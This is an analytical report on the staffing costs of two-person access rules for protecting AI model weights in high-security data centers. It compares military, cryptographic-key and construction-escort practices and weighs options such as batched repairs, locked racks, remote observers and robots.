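The Air Force manual calls time spent waiting for work standby time, which managers have to justify and can allow only when the mission requires it. Watching can count as productive work if it is part of the job, as when a craftsman continuously observes instruments. By that logic, a custodian is working while watching a repair but on standby while waiting in the break room.

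At the illustrative site, the four extra posts in the high case would include 38 hours of standby a day, and the single extra post in the low case would include 8. The Air Force tries to fill standby time with other productive work, and it adds no separate allowance for indirect work at posts because it assumes that staff do this work during standby. An AI data center operator could also schedule indirect work, such as filling in training records, between entries, but a custodian couldn't do it while witnessing a repair.

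The Air Force also builds overtime into many of its staffing calculations. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Manpower and Organization* (2023), all-military work centers normally use an overload factor of 7.7 percent. Each person has 148 available hours a month and is therefore expected to work about 11 more. If the illustrative site planned for the same percentage, its relief factor would fall from 4.87 to 4.52, saving about a third of an employee per post. The operator would still have to pay for the overtime, and staff would have less capacity for callouts.

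No known public audit measures how much time the second person in each pair spends idle across the military. The manual explains how to measure standby at individual work centers, but the total for a guard force includes standby for many reasons besides pairing.

### Who pays for the extra positions?

A calculated requirement of 13 positions doesn't guarantee funding for all 13. The Air Force records each position as either a funded authorization or an unfunded requirement. Commanders who request an increase normally have to offset it with a comparable cut, unless their major command makes an exception. Moving from one guard to two adds 6.4 positions to the requirement in the example above. If the base gets no extra funding, it has to take people from other work, rely on overtime or leave some positions unfilled.

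Temporary civilian staff can cover a short surge, but the Air Force doesn't allow managers to use them for chronic shortages. It tells managers to look for a permanent solution if they expect the need to last more than two years. A permanent two-person access rule would create a need that lasts longer than that.

The staffing standards can also be out of date. *Air Force Manpower Determinants* (Robbert, Harrington and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study focused on support functions, reported that some were old enough to raise doubts about their continued use. A major obstacle to updates was a shortage of staff in the squadrons that develop the standards. Managers of the affected functions can also block a new standard by withholding approval, and Air Force manpower officials told the researchers that some managers see updates as a threat to their existing resources.

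Robbert and colleagues also found that estimates of how long tasks take are prone to error and that the standards have limited influence on funding decisions. A unit's number of funded positions is therefore weak evidence of what pairing costs, and an AI company that copied a military roster would copy any errors in it. The number could be too low because the unit never got the extra people, or too high because nobody has removed positions it no longer needs.

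### Two locks on the key safe

The military rules for cryptographic keys may be a better comparison for model weights than the rules for plutonium, because a key, like model weights, can be copied without removing the original. A key is secret data that encrypts or decrypts messages. According to *Two-Person Integrity*, a Navy training text, two authorized people must be present the whole time staff handle the protected keys. The storage container has two combination locks, and nobody may hold both combinations. Equipment containing the keys needs two locking devices and a physical barrier. An older U.S. Air Force instruction applies two-person integrity to all top secret keys and the equipment that generates them.

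Two locks protect the keys between uses, so the second person can leave. If a unit needs 15 minutes each day to take out, load and return a key, the second person spends 91 hours a year on the task, which would cost about $6,100 at the custodian rate of $67 an hour. The 15 minutes are an assumption, but even an hour a day would cost only about $24,000. By comparison, the second-person role at the illustrative site takes 16 to 58 hours a day.

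Keys are also easier to protect than model weights because they are small and replaceable. A unit can lock its keys in a safe and replace them if it suspects that someone has copied them. A laboratory can't keep weights in a safe while thousands of servers are using them, and replacing a stolen model doesn't stop the thief from running the old one.

Key handling also has some fixed staffing costs. Before a US contractor can open an account for accountable communications security material, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires final security clearances for its facility security officer, its account manager and an alternate manager. At a small company, most of these people and the witnesses probably have other duties, so key handling slightly reduces the time they have for their ordinary work.

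The services can relax some of their requirements. The U.S. Army's *Safeguarding and Controlling Communications Security Material* lets units request waivers with a justification. The Army's intelligence chief can approve these requests or delegate that power to a division chief who is a colonel or the civilian equivalent. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-1E* (2017) mentions minimizing costs alongside improving security. Neither service is known to have published how many waivers it has granted to save staff, so it is unclear how often a shortage of second persons leads to an exception.

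### Escorts on a construction budget

The costs are more visible when workers build or renovate a classified facility. Intelligence Community Directive 705, which the SL5 draft also draws on, governs rooms for the most sensitive intelligence. On some of these projects, construction surveillance technicians watch the work to make sure nobody hides a listening device or weakens the room's protection. Escorts accompany workers who lack a clearance. Like a two-person access rule, this supervision adds staff, though one escort can often watch several workers.

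Beyond SOF's *Cleared Construction Security Technician (CST)* describes a contract covering security management, construction surveillance, access control and temporary security equipment. The technician in General Dynamics' *Construction Surveillance Technician (CST) II* also trains and manages uniformed escorts, keeps their logs, inspects deliveries and photographs the work for the facility's approval file. Hiring only the escorts would leave much of this work undone.

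Job advertisements give some idea of the wages:

- ClearanceJobs' *Construction Surveillance Technician* offers $25 an hour for an entry-level job that requires a top secret clearance, and $37.50 for overtime. The normal week is 50 to 60 hours.
- Another ClearanceJobs posting offers $25 to $37 for technicians with at least three years of experience in the building trades. They need State Department certification or an equivalent, and must recertify every year.
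- IDS International offers $37 plus a daily allowance for meals and lodging, and requires overtime.
- IDS International's *Construction Surveillance Technician* offers $44 in Aurora, Colorado, for someone who already has a higher-level clearance and a polygraph.

The next table shows the cost of one technician at these wages for a 26-week project, assuming time and a half after 40 hours. It excludes benefits, travel and the contractor's overhead and profit, so a customer's bill would be considerably higher.

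| Hourly wage | 26 weeks at 40 hours | 26 weeks at 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $26,000 | $35,750 |
| $37 | $38,480 | $52,910 |
| $44 | $45,760 | $62,920 |

A project with 12 uncleared workers would need four escorts if it followed the Department of Energy's limit of three visitors per cleared escort in security areas. With the escorts at $25 an hour each and one technician at $44, wages would total about $150,000 for 26 weeks of 40 hours, or $206,000 at 50 hours a week. The long hours in the advertisements could reflect a shortage of cleared staff, but builders may just be working long days to finish on time.

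A laboratory that refitted an empty hall could budget for escorts in the same way, with a start date, an end date and a contractor's invoice. After the hall reopened, its own custodians would probably take over the escorting, and the cost would become part of ordinary payroll.

### Costs without a budget line

The table shows where the costs of each arrangement would usually appear. The last column is partly inference, because government budgets seldom break these items down.

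| Cost | Where it appears | What the budget hides |
|---|---|---|
| Second guard at a military post | Crew size in the unit's staffing calculation | Whether the extra positions are funded |
| Monitoring and medical checks | Staffing of commanders' offices and clinics | Time taken from other duties |
| Second person for cryptographic keys | Ordinary unit payroll | Short interruptions to other work |
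| Escorts during classified construction | Project contract | Delays to the builders while they wait |
| Escorts after the facility opens | Ordinary unit payroll | Most of the cost |

When a unit uses existing staff as the second person, its payroll can stay the same while its output falls. If the illustrative site adopted the rule without hiring anyone, in the high case witnessing would take the time of nearly 12 employees away from other tasks. Managers might see only a longer repair queue and blame the technicians or the hardware.

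An AI operator can avoid this by recording the second person's time under its own timesheet code, with separate entries for witnessing and standby. The timesheets would then show which hours the rule added and which the site would have paid for anyway. If a vendor visit already needed one escort, for example, only the second custodian's hours should count as a cost of the rule.

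## Which designs and working practices reduce the number of paired entries?

The illustrative site has 16 to 58 paired entries a day for repairs and routine work, plus 96 if guards walk through the halls every hour. The operator can reduce this number by doing several jobs on one visit, moving equipment or weights so that fewer jobs happen inside a weight-holding room, or finding a substitute for the second person. Several of these options leave servers idle, which at this site often costs more than a custodian's time.

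### Repairing servers in batches

If a spare has taken over from a broken server, the repair can wait. Suppose again that the site has 20 repairs a day, five in each hall, and that each takes a pair 105 minutes. The ticket, the replacement and the log take 60 of those minutes for every server. The other 45 minutes are needed only once per visit, because the pair can start on the next server while the previous one runs its tests.

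Visiting each hall once a day cuts daily entries from 20 to 4, and a fault waits an average of 12 hours for the next visit. Visiting twice a day means 8 entries and an average wait of 6 hours. The operator could also send a pair in whenever a hall has two broken servers, which halves the original 20 entries and adds an average wait of 2.4 hours. The table shows how many spares the site needs to have enough 99.9 percent of the time, assuming, as before, that a repair otherwise takes 24 hours. The figures exclude the time a server waits for its turn during a visit.

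| When a pair goes in | Paired entries a day | Extra servers out of use, on average | Spares needed | Labor saved a year | Cost of extra spares a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For every fault | 20 | 0 | 35 | – | – |
| When two servers in a hall are broken | 10 | 2 | 37 | $370,000 | $0.4 million to $1.3 million |
| Twice a day in each hall | 8 | 5 | 42 | $440,000 | $1.3 million to $4.7 million |
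| Once a day in each hall | 4 | 10 | 48 | $580,000 | $2.5 million to $8.7 million |

Daily visits save 24 hours of labor a day, the equivalent of one round-the-clock post, but the 13 extra spares cost at least four times as much. The savings would cover that cost only if a GPU-hour were worth less than about $0.64. Waiting for a second fault roughly breaks even at the low GPU price of $2.74. A site that already kept 10 percent of its servers idle as spares, as IBM does, could leave ten more servers broken at almost no cost. Daily visits might also make sense at a site that can't find enough custodians. In either case, a pair must still respond immediately to a fault that stops a whole job.

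Routine jobs are easier to combine because delaying them leaves no equipment idle. If a pair inspects the hall or checks the cooling on the same visit as a repair, the site avoids up to 8 of the 16 daily entries in the low case, or up to 16 of the 58 in the high case, although the work takes just as long.

The high case also includes 21 return visits a day for repairs that fail their tests. The pair could avoid many of these by swapping the whole server for a working one and sending the broken one to a workshop outside the protected area, where a technician can work alone. Swapping the server would not help when the fault is in a cable. Avoiding all 21 visits would save 21 hours of second-person time a day, or about $510,000 a year. The operator would have to remove or wipe the server's drives before it left and inspect the server before it came back.

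### Four visits a year, or none

The internet's domain name system has an even more restrictive schedule. Its root zone, the directory at the top of the system, depends on a secret signing key that staff normally use about four times a year, at scheduled ceremonies. PTI, an affiliate of the internet body ICANN, performs the IANA functions and operates the key. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) lists two-person integrity and dual occupancy among its security concepts. The trusted roles include ceremony administrators, internal witnesses and the people who control the safes. Everyone in these roles needs a background check at least every five years, and contractors without one may enter only if trusted staff escort and directly supervise them.

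Assuming ten people attend each of the four annual ceremonies for eight hours, the ceremonies take 320 person-hours a year, worth about $21,000 at the custodian rate of $67 an hour. This many people can attend because each ceremony produces enough signed material for the following months. Staff can't repair a GPU before it fails, so an AI site can copy this schedule only for planned work.

From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers without any visits, in a sealed, nitrogen-filled cylinder on the seabed off Orkney. Microsoft reported that they failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land, and suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into things had helped. These were ordinary cloud servers, which use much less power than today's GPU servers.

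Even if the Natick improvement cut failures from 20 a day to 2.5, a site that never repaired anything would lose about 31 percent of its servers in five years. Over that time, it would be missing an average of 16 percent of its capacity, worth roughly $390 million a year at the low GPU price. Without the improvement, it would lose 44 percent of its servers in the first year.

### Locks on the racks

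In a conventional hall with open racks, anyone on the floor can plug a device into a server. Google removes or disables unneeded ports, encrypts stored data and, in some cases, locks racks inside secure enclosures. Sensors report events such as an inserted device or an open door. If a rack door alarm coincides with a signal that someone has opened a server, software can stop sensitive services, wipe their data, cut the rack off from the network and move its work elsewhere. Google says this prevents even an attacker who reaches a machine from extracting any data. Its description, last updated in May 2024, includes no test results.

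Locking the racks might persuade an assessor to let one person make more visits alone, since a cleaner, for example, couldn't touch the servers, though the number of visits would stay the same. If one person could handle routine visits and guard sweeps, the site would save $520,000 to $720,000 a year. At four servers per rack, the site has 3,125 racks, so the saving over five years is $830 to $1,140 per rack. The locks, sensors and installation would have to cost less than that for the site to save money. An SL5 site would have to add only part of this equipment, because Thiergart and colleagues already call for shielded rack enclosures around machines that process protected models.

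Repairs are harder to do without a pair because the technician has to open the rack. The operator could move the rack's work elsewhere and wipe its servers first, which would leave a lone technician little to steal, but this usually costs more than pairing. For a 90-minute repair, the second custodian's time costs about $117. Idling the rack's three healthy servers during the repair costs $99 to $343, and idling the 68 healthy GPUs in a 72-GPU rack costs $279 to $971. If moving the work interrupts a job on all 100,000 GPUs for even five minutes, the interruption costs at least $22,800.

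Automatic wiping also needs a maintenance setting, or every repair would trigger it. Anyone who can turn on that setting without a second person can defeat the alarm. The operator could require two people to approve it from a control room, which adds no paired entries to the hall.

### Moving power and cooling out of the hall

Some paired entries happen only because batteries, switchgear or coolant pumps share a room with the servers. A new building can put this equipment in adjoining rooms. An ordinary technician or vendor could then enter those rooms alone, provided the equipment had no network path to the weights.

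If placing pumps and switchgear outside the halls moved half of the routine entries and half of the vendor visits out with them, the site would save about $190,000 to $380,000 a year in second-person and escort time and keep many outsiders away from the servers. Some cooling work would still have to be done in the hall because the hoses and couplings run to the servers. Moving pumps and switchgear out of an existing hall would probably cost far more than the escorts, so this is a decision for the architect when the hall is designed.

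Moving network equipment to a separate room helps less. If the switches carry traffic between the servers, the room still has a path to the weights, and the SL5 draft would treat it as part of the Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues also list the isolation of power, cooling and fire suppression shared by several Red Zones as an open question, so a room that seems exempt now may later require two-person access.

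### Why inference needs less protected space than training

The operator could also protect fewer machines. This is easiest for storage, because a terabyte of weights fits on one drive and an encrypted backup can sit in a safe. It is harder for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Still, the weights don't change, and one copy of a one-terabyte model fits on two H100 servers. These servers only need to receive requests and send answers, so the operator can block almost all other traffic.

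Training changes the weights at every step, exchanges data among thousands of accelerators and writes checkpoints to storage, while researchers keep changing the code. The protected area therefore has to include the cluster, its network and its storage.

A service with millions of users may still have copies of the model on every server in a hall. Controlling access to the hall would matter less if the weights were readable only inside the chips. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have published a report on confidential inference, which keeps data readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. But as Thiergart and colleagues point out, makers of current commercial accelerators do not intend them to resist physical attacks. A technician with an open server is well placed to carry out such an attack.

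*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant enclosure with a minimal interface to the outside. If it worked, technicians could handle the module without gaining access to the weights, and the two-person rule might need to cover only a workshop where someone opened a module.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, describe similar enclosures for accelerators, meant mainly to let developers prove how they use their chips. One version permanently disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Their requirements state that the system must either allow regular maintenance or keep working when some of the hardware has failed. Sealing a unit would favor swapping it over repairing it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace ordinary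 ones in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent would be a significant burden in typical cases. The illustrative site's GPUs would rent for about $2.4 billion a year at the low price, so a 1 percent increase would be $24 million, ten times the cost of four extra posts. The savings on custodians would be far too small to pay for such hardware, so a laboratory would have to want it for security reasons.

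Dividing the site into smaller zones can also create new entries. The SL5 draft limits how much data can leave each Weight Enclave over the network and requires encrypted physical media for larger transfers. A laboratory that carried one new model version a day between enclaves in different halls would add two paired entries a day.

### RAND's design for inference only

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 4, 2026) presents a design for Security Level 5 facilities that only run trained models. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and connects them through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND considers this possible today with proven technologies, although in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach level 5. The design's narrower purpose presumably explains much of the difference between the two assessments.

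The facilities would have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Because of these constraints, RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use. Fixed software should reduce visits to investigate problems after updates, but GPUs and power supplies would still fail.

Batching would suit such a facility better than a training site. With 1,000 servers and IBM's crash rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, it would need 20 to 50 repairs a month. A weekly round would leave an average of two to six servers waiting. If each copy of the model ran on two servers, these failures would put at most 12 servers out of use, or about 1 percent, and the other copies could keep running. At the higher crash rate, one pair of workers would need more than a 12-hour shift to finish the round. These figures are illustrative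 and don't come from RAND's design.

### Watching by video

A remote observer can follow several repairs at once. In the high case, technicians spend 58 hours a day in the halls, so an average of 2.4 visits are under way at any time. One observer on duty around the clock, watching up to four visits, could replace the four extra posts and save about $1.75 million a year. In the low case, the site needs only one extra post, so an observer saves nothing unless someone in the alarm station can watch.

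A camera above the aisle may not show what a technician's hands are doing inside a server. A remote observer can't hold a cable, help an injured technician or stop someone from walking out with a drive, though a guard at the door might stop them. Someone watching four screens at night also seems even more likely to lose attention than someone watching one colleague.

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes linking tamper-evident cameras and access logs to proofs of what hardware is installed, then letting third parties check them. This would make it harder to edit the footage after a theft. Unless someone watched the cameras live, though, it would only help the site find out afterward what had happened.

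### Guards as trained witnesses

Guards are already on site at night, and some could become custodians. A guard costs about $67,000 a year, including the vetting allowance. If top-tier vetting and monitoring added $20,000 in pay and benefits to that, filling the four posts with guards would still cost about $640,000 a year less than filling them with technicians.

Training could make a guard a better witness without teaching them everything a technician knows. The guard could check the server's number against the work order, record the serial numbers of the parts that go in and out, and stop the job if the technician opens anything else. A guard would probably still miss subtle tampering with the right server. The site would also need another guard free to answer alarms while the first watches the technician.

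Repair visits could also reduce the number of guard sweeps. If a pair walks through the hall at the end of a repair, an assessor might count that as the sweep for the hour. In the high case, this could replace up to 58 of the 96 daily sweeps, though the number would be lower in practice because some visits fall in the same hour.

### What robots do in live data centers

Fortune (2026) reports that robot dogs already guard large AI data centers and that Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, sees high demand from AI companies. If robots or fixed sensors took over every hourly sweep, they would eliminate the 96 paired entries a day that the sweeps require. But the SL5 draft bans wireless devices, so a robot dog would have to patrol without a radio link and upload its video at a wired dock, which makes fixed sensors look simpler.

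Repairs are much harder to automate. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), based on WIRED's reporting, describes trials at Meta's data centers:

- At Altoona, Iowa, two-armed robots from Watney Robotics have been learning to swap network cables since June 2025. They are slower than people and work under supervision.
- In New Albany, Ohio, ABB robots are reseating components.
- Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that turns servers off and on again.

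One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping system could eliminate up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots aren't equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Its inventory robots have trouble with corners and can't tell green indicator lights from red ones. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

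Other companies' work also falls short of regular unattended repair. Data Center Dynamics reports that Google is testing robots to handle drives and equipment, and is particularly interested in using them to move heavy GPU racks. Microsoft's *CRAFT* team has demonstrated a robot that removes and replaces every connector on a GB200 switch, which is close to the work that Meta's robots can't yet do. In another demonstration, one arm parts the cables with a tool inspired by chopsticks while a second arm plugs in an optical module. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, a paper by members of the same team, described an entirely self-maintaining data center as "many years away." Robotics has advanced since then, but the Meta trials don't suggest that such a data center exists yet.

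If robots could do 10 of the site's paired repairs a day without anyone in the hall, they would save 35 hours of labor a day, or about $850,000 a year, before the cost of buying and maintaining them. A robot that needs a supervisor beside it saves no entries, and it may add some if staff have to retrieve it when it breaks down in an aisle. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for data centers where robots would do routine servicing, lists robots that can recover other robots among the technologies that still need developing.

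### Which substitutes would the SL5 draft allow?

The draft requires two authorized *individuals* to be *present*, which rules out most of the cheaper substitutes. The table assumes the occupied-room reading.

| Substitute | Does it satisfy the current wording? |
|---|---|
| A guard with top-tier vetting | Yes |
| An ordinary guard alongside one custodian | Only under the one-custodian reading |
| A remote observer watching one technician | No, because the observer isn't present |
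| One technician working with a robot | No, because the robot isn't an authorized individual |
| One person among locked racks | No, because the rule applies to the whole Red Zone |
| A robot working in an empty hall | Probably |

Using a robot in an empty hall satisfies the wording of the two-person rule because nobody enters. But a single operator who can tell the robot to remove a drive has more or less the access the rule was meant to prevent. The site should require two people to approve any command that opens a rack or removes a part. If the operators' control room is on the protected network, the two-person rule applies there too.
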